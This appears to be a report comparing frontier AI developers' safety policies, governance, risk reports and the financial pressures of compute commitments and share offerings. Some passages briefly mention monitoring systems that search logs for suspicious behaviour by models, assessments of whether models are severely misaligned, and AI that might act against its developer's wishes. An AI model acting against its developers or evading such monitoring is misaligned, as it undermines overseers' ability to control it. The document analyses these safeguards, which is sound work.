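For models that could help create new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least that strong to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threats. For the industry as a whole, it recommends considerably stronger safeguards that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past. This would probably require security near a level that RAND, a research institute, designed to stop most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that standard alone.

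A similar gap exists for automated research, the threshold Anthropic now says it has met. The company plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and carry out ambitious security research. It recommends that the industry go further and make sure that even malicious insiders, including a chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

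Anthropic publishes some of its plans as dated goals, which it describes as less than hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, about three months early.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a threshold. Its staff then prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

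### The risk report

Anthropic explains its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks within 30 days.

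Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. The company argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways its staff have missed. Listing the claims separately helps critics because they can challenge a particular one. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which is an odd choice because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself can be trusted.

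Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic was more secretive about the speed of its research. It gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

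The policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

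### Who approves, and what staff can do if they disagree

Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the final say under Anthropic's policy, which doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. After approving a Risk Report, they send it to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

At least 200 employees can see the unredacted final report. Any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and can choose between the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of these complaints. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly.

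These protections are fairly good for someone who has spotted a breach. They do less for an employee who thinks the executives followed every step and still reached the wrong answer. That person can give feedback, which the board and the trust will see, or go public, but neither action can stop the release.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Its advice doesn't bind Sam Altman or the Safety and Security Committee, and the committee can overrule Altman. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version of the company's framework listed its AGI Safety Council as an example. Google's own employees sit on these bodies, and the framework doesn't make clear whose view prevails if they disagree.

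### Monitoring after release

Anthropic must keep using the safeguards it described in its latest Risk Report, or track any changes and report the noteworthy ones. In the next report, it also reconsiders whether its past decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable. Its August report describes automated systems that review its models' activity inside the company, and others that can block an action.

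The policy doesn't specify any discovery that would require Anthropic to withdraw a model. If a serious problem appeared after release, the same two executives would have to make a new judgment, with customers already depending on the product.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Under a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, however, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't implement required safeguards immediately, so temporary measures could have taken the place of a pause.

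In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment. Its main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

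In his *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic separating what it will do from what it recommends for everyone. He argues that the company should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do, and he doesn't expect the new policy to make that happen.

Anthropic reasonably replies that a burdensome safeguard may achieve little if a careless rival takes Anthropic's place. But that depends on how far Anthropic would fall behind and whether the rival would take advantage of its lead, and the policy includes no estimate of either. A firm promise to pause also reassures competitors that they can be careful without losing ground to Anthropic. The new policy reassures them less, because Anthropic's restraint now depends partly on theirs.

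Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which seems the most likely kind of trouble. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

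Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it clarified in April. On November 30 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that dropping the promise did not make Anthropic unwilling to slow down. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under more pressure, because the company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

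In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes a general halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal-risk argument concerns only the risk that a new model adds. For example, existing models might create a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a new model might raise it to 2.1%. That total may be far too high, but withholding the new model would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, and people would lose whatever benefits the model offers.

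This reasoning is most convincing when attackers can already get a rival model that does nearly the same thing and can't be recalled. It is much less convincing for AI that might act against its developer's wishes, because a dangerous system at one company doesn't make another company's any safer. If five companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

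Small additions also accumulate. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points raise the total by one percentage point, though each developer could truthfully say that its own share was small. Each release becomes part of the baseline the next developer uses to measure its contribution.

Anthropic allows the argument, but a decision that relies heavily on it also needs approval from the board and the trust. When Anthropic uses the argument because it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

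The executives have some influence over whether this requirement applies. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, they don't need the marginal-risk argument and can approve the report themselves. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the approvals arrive before the company proceeds, which is a fair question because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a different schedule from its model releases.

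Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and that loosening the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind noted in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

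### How the policies score against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed comparison. They scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices the twelve already use would have scored 54%.

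| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The 54% is the simple average of the four figures in the last column, so the areas appear to carry equal weight. Governance has the largest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. It should also be among the easier areas to improve, because companies can copy arrangements from other industries without waiting for advances in AI research.

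One governance criterion is whether a company has an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff independent of a decision check how colleagues made it.

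It was often unclear who made the final decision. Stelling and colleagues point out that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't specify who holds a veto. If nobody in particular has to decide whether to pause, it is hard to hold anyone responsible when a pause doesn't happen.

Stelling and colleagues measured whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and the scoring involves some judgment. Low scores are also less surprising for a young industry than they would be for an airline. Anthropic's 34% dates from December 2025, when its policy still contained the commitment to pause, so it doesn't show whether the February rewrite made the policy better or worse.

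### Why acceptable risk is hard to define

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A complete definition needs a severity and a probability, such as a chance of no more than one in 100,000 per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability.

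In ordinary risk management, a company decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, with a particular use and likely users in mind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for frontier AI. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, and the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

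Better science would help companies estimate the probability of a disaster, but it wouldn't settle how large a probability is acceptable, especially when most of the people exposed to the risk have never agreed to it. Companies may also avoid publishing a maximum acceptable probability because they would have to defend it. Even a rough figure would be useful, because a company that later raised it from one in a million to one in ten thousand would visibly be lowering its standards, whereas a change in what it means by "acceptable" is much easier to miss.

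### Do the policies say who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simple test for a company that claims to control its risks. The company should name a person who owns the decision, give a date when the arrangement takes effect, and publish a number that someone else can measure. It should also show that someone has used the power to stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

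Anthropic does best on the first point because it assigns the decision to two identifiable posts. It would do better still if it specified which of the two prevails when they disagree. OpenAI identifies its chief executive as the decision-maker, though he can delegate the decision. Google DeepMind assigns it to a body, which is the kind of answer Rosenbacke and colleagues reject. All three policies have dates.

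None of these companies publishes the most useful numbers, such as how many release decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. Anthropic's policy includes many figures about procedure, such as deadlines and the minimum number of employees who see a full report, but none about results. Its board gets quarterly information on suspected breaches, so the company could publish at least those totals with little extra work.

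Anthropic's November pause seems to show that the company can use its power to stop. But Amodei announced the pause himself, and nobody has publicly tested whether the board, the trust or the officer could hold back a release that he wanted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't report in their frameworks any test of their own powers to stop a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also like each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which gives some idea of the second figure, although METR called that work preliminary. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a long review can still be a poor one. Outsiders would mainly use the comparison to notice if the time for checking kept shrinking.

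A company could formally meet this standard and still make bad decisions. Its staff might run weak tests, or its executives might properly record a good objection and then dismiss it. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

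## Financial filings and spending committed years ahead

Much of a company's continuing costs during a safety delay come from compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. The company must often pay for this capacity whether or not it uses it.

### How a compute commitment works

Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A developer therefore has to decide now how many chips it will want in 2028, before it knows how good its models will be or how many customers will pay for them.

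Suppliers want firm commitments because many of them borrow to build. Oracle, for example, borrowed $46 billion in the year to May 2026, more than the $32 billion in cash its operations produced, according to Zinner's *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (2026).

Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) sets out Anthropic's terms with its four main cloud suppliers. The Google figure below comes from a later filing and is slightly higher than the paper's.

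| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivered |

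If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The SpaceX agreements are easier to leave but cost more each month, about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. SpaceX, which trains competing models, can also cancel, so Anthropic could lose much of its capacity at three months' notice.

Anthropic also leases equipment from Broadcom, a chip company, which offers to lend it the money for the rent. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), the interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. At 9%, an unpaid debt doubles in about eight years.

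Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to use. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September.

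The company told investors that to meet its spending commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", but it also told them to expect slower growth.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $475 billion to $901 billion in about two weeks. The lower figure, which Kahn gives, covers only cloud purchases. Adding chip leases brings it to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion from the same filing, in which Anthropic had left the total blank. The company put the total at $895.4 billion on November 2, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The final prospectus also gives roughly $900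 billion, according to Zinner.

Some of the increase from $750 billion to $900 billion came from new commitments. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, for instance, rose by almost $7 billion in a week. Much of the rest may come from an agreement to buy capacity on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for that capacity, which is about as much as the whole increase, but left the estimate out of the table of commitments in its first filing.

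Even the final figure includes money Anthropic might not have to pay. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis, points to $213.8 billion of commitments that could already be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise money. According to the analyst Nick Patience, Anthropic may be able to end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site.

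The payments are also spread over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including the $70.7 billion due in the first year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | About 50% |
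| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, excluding stock pay |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but reported a loss in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents.

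Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting effect. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising valuation forced it to record a higher value for notes that were due to turn into shares. Its cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). But revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay and differs from the cash OpenAI spent.

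OpenAI's commitments are harder to assess. In November 2025, TBPN Digest (2025) put them at $1.4 trillion, or 35 years of revenue at the latest quarter's pace. The equivalent figure for Anthropic is about 13 years. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed which agreements were binding, when it could terminate them, or whether some payments depended on its revenue. Its true liability could therefore be far below $1.4 trillion, and people outside the companies involved can't check.

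### Developers with other businesses to fall back on

Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Meta about $72 billion. Their operations generated about $165 billion and $116 billion in cash that year, so both could have survived even if all of that spending had been wasted. Early in 2026, Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Spending that much would use roughly all the cash each company generated in 2025, which leaves less room for a mistake.

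These companies can still wait longer than a specialist AI developer to release a new model, because advertising revenue pays this year's suppliers. Their executives may want to release it quickly for other reasons, such as protecting the advertising business from a rival's chatbot. Alibaba is in a similar position, with online shopping revenue to help pay for the investment of at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years that it promised in February 2025.

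SpaceX also has rocket and satellite internet businesses, but they protect it from a fall in demand for AI less than they seem to. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. If so, SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from renting computers to a competitor that will soon be able to leave with 90 days' notice. A fall in demand for AI would hurt both SpaceX's own AI business and its rental income.

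### What a 90-day delay would cost

If Anthropic finished a model and then held it back for 90 days, it would still have to pay for computing. Kahn puts the company's first-half costs at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development. The total is $12.1 billion, or about $6 billion per 90 days. That may include some costs other than computing, because Zinner puts computing and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion for the half-year.

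Either way, the bill has since grown. It was $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, and the commitments due over the following year average $17.7 billion a quarter.

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it went public, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, that makes about $248 billion, assuming the company roughly broke even in between.

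| Basis for the 90-day computing bill | Amount | Share of $248 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2026, from Kahn's figures | $6 billion | 2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 4% |
| Average for the year to September 2027 | $17.7 billion | 7% |

These shares assume that Anthropic pays the whole bill from savings. In practice its older models would keep earning money, and at the third quarter's rate they would almost cover even the highest bill. If every customer stopped paying for 90 days, Anthropic would also need about $5.7 billion for its other costs, and the total would still be less than a tenth of its cash.

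OpenAI could also afford a delay, though less comfortably. It spent about $21 billion in the third quarter, excluding stock pay, so 90 days without revenue would use about 16% of the $130 billion it reportedly holds.

Delaying the new model by a quarter would cost more in lost growth. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue would reach $193.6 billion in the year to September 2027 if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. If that growth depended entirely on the new model, the delay would keep revenue flat for one quarter before it grew at the old rate again. The year's revenue would then be about $132 billion, or $62 billion less. If revenue instead grew by $5.4 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the same delay would cost about $22 billion.

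Both estimates are probably too high. Some customers would still pay for older models, and others might buy later. Anthropic could also use the idle chips for research, including safety tests on the model it was holding back. But its computing bill would be the same with or without a release, so its profit would fall by most of the revenue it lost.

Anthropic needs that growth to meet its commitments. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the $475 billion of cloud purchases equals about seven years of revenue. The payments due before the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, more than the company's current revenue. To keep computing costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have to bring in an average of about $183 billion a year. Williams (2026) similarly concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue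 must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, Anthropic would earn only $81.7 billion in the year to September 2027, by Cape Fear Advisors' figures. The $70.7 billion of commitments due that year would take 87% of that.

Even then, the company would have time before it ran out of cash. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level until the end of 2030, other costs didn't change and Anthropic signed no new contracts, it would take in about $288 billion and spend about $548 billion. The $260 billion difference is slightly more than the cash it has now. A company that stopped releasing better models would probably lose customers and run out sooner, but not within months.

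The pressure to release therefore comes mainly from growth that Anthropic has already promised to pay for, not from a shortage of cash today. It can afford one 90-day delay. Repeated delays, or one that let a rival take its customers permanently, would be much more dangerous. Its backers have added a little to the pressure because Google can withhold funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Only $10 billion of that funding remained after the share sale, so losing it would hurt but wouldn't be decisive.

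### Buying too much or too little

In his interview with Patel, Amodei described the danger of buying too much computing. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If he had assumed that this growth would continue, he might have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Growth that came a year later than he forecast would ruin the company, even if he was right about the technology.

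Amodei also gave a simplified example of how forecasts determine profit. A developer spends $100 billion on computing, uses half of it to serve customers and earns $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. Lower demand than forecast leaves more chips for research but reduces or eliminates the profit, while higher demand raises profit but leaves fewer chips for research. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he was still saying that it was hard to predict how much computing the company would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

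A company that buys too little computing capacity loses customers to competitors and may fall behind in research. Anthropic seems to have made a mild version of this mistake in 2026. Patience cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic also had to rent the expensive short-term capacity that pushed it into a loss. It lost some profit and goodwill but was never close to bankruptcy.

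In November 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much", the technology site CIOL reported. He argued that large projects take years to build and that demand was already outpacing supply.

A standard formula for ordering stock helps compare the two positions. Let *m* be the profit a company misses on each unit of capacity it lacks, and *u* its loss on each unused unit. To maximise expected profit, the company should buy capacity until the chance of having too much equals *m* / (*m* + *u*). If *m* and *u* are equal, that chance is 50%.

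According to EconoTimes, Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. A company that bought only enough computing capacity for that case would be acting as if an unused unit cost nine times as much as a missing one. That could be reasonable if too many unused units would bankrupt it. Anthropic has probably bought more, since the 10th percentile tests whether it would survive and doesn't necessarily limit its orders. Altman's view implies a much higher chance of having too much capacity.

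Neither Altman nor Amodei is a neutral judge. Altman was defending deals OpenAI had already announced, and Amodei was promoting Anthropic's caution when he suggested that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet". Anthropic's own commitments have grown a great deal since then, though its revenue has too.

The formula also leaves out harm to the public, which could become more likely if a developer buys either too much or too little computing capacity. A developer with too much needs sales quickly to pay for it. One with too little has to divide scarce chips between customers and research, and safety research may lose out because it doesn't bring in revenue. Amodei's example doesn't separate safety research from other research.

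### Payments, release dates and motives

No filing so far shows that a company rushed a release to meet a payment, but filings couldn't easily rule this out. Companies report revenue and costs each quarter, but they don't publish when executives argued about a model or why they decided as they did.

Release dates are poor evidence of a company's motives. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 system card ten days before its shares began trading and announced its pause on releases eleven days after trading began. An investor might suspect that the company wanted good news for the sale and felt free to be careful afterwards. It is also possible that the tests finished in early November and that the concerns behind the pause were new. An outsider would need board minutes, test schedules and internal messages to tell these explanations apart.

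In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. His statement is good evidence that the pressure exists, because a chief executive has little reason to invent it, but it doesn't show whether the pressure changed any particular decision.

Anthropic must now publish quarterly results, so outsiders will at least be able to compare its releases and delays with when its payments are due. They will be able to do the same for OpenAI if it goes public in 2027 and discloses its contracts in similar detail.

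## What investors, founders and staff stand to gain

Investors, founders and staff at a frontier developer would gain very different amounts from a risky release, and lose different amounts if it went wrong. Shareholders have the most lopsided position, because limited liability caps their losses but not their gains.

### Two plans with the same average value

Suppose a company owes lenders $60 billion and must choose between two plans. Each plan is equally likely to go well or badly.

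| | Careful plan | Bold plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's value if the plan goes well | $110 billion | $180 billion |
| Company's value if it goes badly | $90 billion | $20 billion |
| Average value of the company | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Lenders' average share | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| Shareholders' average share | $40 billion | $60 billion |

Under the careful plan, the company can always repay its debt, and shareholders keep either $50 billion or $30 billion. Under the bold plan, they keep either $120 billion or nothing. The bold plan creates no extra value, but on average it moves $20 billion from the lenders to the shareholders.

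Shareholders might even choose a plan that wastes money. If the company were worth only $150 billion when the bold plan succeeded, its average value would fall to $85 billion. Shareholders would still get $45 billion on average, more than under the careful plan.

Lenders know this and, unlike the people an AI disaster would injure, can protect themselves with conditions and higher interest. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent, and Rijo found that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach.

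The effect disappears if a company has no debts and harms nobody, because shareholders then bear all the losses as well as receiving the gains. It is also weak while a company is worth far more than it owes. Anthropic's shareholders had about $1.5 trillion to lose at the offering price. That gave them a good reason to avoid an ordinary scandal or lawsuit, but not to worry about damage beyond that sum.

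### Investors who have paid for growth

A venture fund buys stakes in many young companies and expects most to disappoint. A fund that puts $1 billion into each of ten companies still triples its money if nine fail completely and the tenth stake grows to $30 billion. Such a fund has little reason to invest in a company that aims to be safe and moderately successful.

An investor whose $1 billion has become $30 billion has much more to lose than before. But new investors keep arriving at higher prices, and they need further growth to make a profit. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital explained the appeal of Anthropic's May funding round by saying the company was in a position to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead" (GIC, 2026). The round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and by November the offering price implied a gain of more than 40% per share.

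Few earlier investors have sold shares. According to Anthropic, existing shareholders sold about 2% of the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering and received about $2 billion of the $93.5 billion raised. Most of the others must wait up to 180 days to sell, so they will still care about the share price next spring.

SpaceX's June offering eventually raised $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the valuation from SpaceX's prospectus. Meta, by contrast, went public long before the current AI boom.

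| Company | Share sale | Amount | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Public offering and private sale, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| SpaceX | Public offering, June 2026 | $85.7 billion | $1.765 trillion |
| OpenAI | Private round, completed March 2026 | $122 billion | About $852 billion |
| Meta | Public offering, 2012 | $16 billion | About $104 billion |

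OpenAI may have become more valuable since then. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a further sale in November.

Anthropic's public investors paid about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz notes that the company will pay no dividends, so they can profit only by selling at a higher price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 on their third (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), by which point anyone who had bought at the opening price had lost 21%.

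### Suppliers that own shares in their customers

Seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Zinner points out that five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion.

AMD and Google had already promised some of this money. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use, and its November purchase counts towards that total. Google's purchase likewise reduced the financing it had promised for later. Both companies gave up some control over when they invest, because Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get that part of the money.

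When a customer grows, a supplier that owns shares in it gains from both higher computing sales and a higher share price, and the gain on the shares can be larger. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $200 billion at the offering price, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. AllMind reports that Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A long delay at Anthropic could therefore cost Amazon a lot even if Anthropic paid every computing bill on time.

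OpenAI has similar backers. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing from Nvidia. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in total for about 13% of the company, according to 财闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). That stake would be worth about $111 billion at the March valuation.

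Anthropic's investors have different interests. Google and Microsoft train competing models, so a delay at Anthropic would hurt their investment but might help their own products. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It might lose little if one of them paused, since the other could buy the chips, but it would lose heavily if every developer slowed down together. Anthropic's promises to wait depend partly on what its competitors do, and some of the industry's most important suppliers have a financial reason to oppose a joint slowdown.

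### Funds that own a little of everything

An index fund holds shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, roughly in proportion to their size. If an AI disaster damaged banks, hospitals and power companies, the fund would lose money on all of them. Much of the harm that a developer can ignore would therefore fall on the fund's investors.

A fund might have 2% of its money in one developer and 98% in other companies. If a risky release raised the developer's value by 10%, the fund would gain 0.2%. But if the release also carried a 1% chance of a disaster that would cut the value of the other companies by a quarter, the fund's expected loss from the disaster would be about 0.25%. The fund should then oppose the release, although an investor who owned only the developer would support it.

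That conclusion would reverse if the new model also made the other companies just 0.1% more valuable, because the fund would then come out ahead and should support the release. Fund managers would have to estimate the chance of disaster, which the developers themselves can't do reliably. Index funds have a better reason than most shareholders to care about AI safety, but their managers have little reason to pay for the research, because they compete on low fees and every rival fund would share the benefit. A fund that must hold whatever is in its index also can't threaten to sell a company's shares.

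### Staff with most of their wealth in one company

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, or closer to $16 million if the total includes the founders' shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring.

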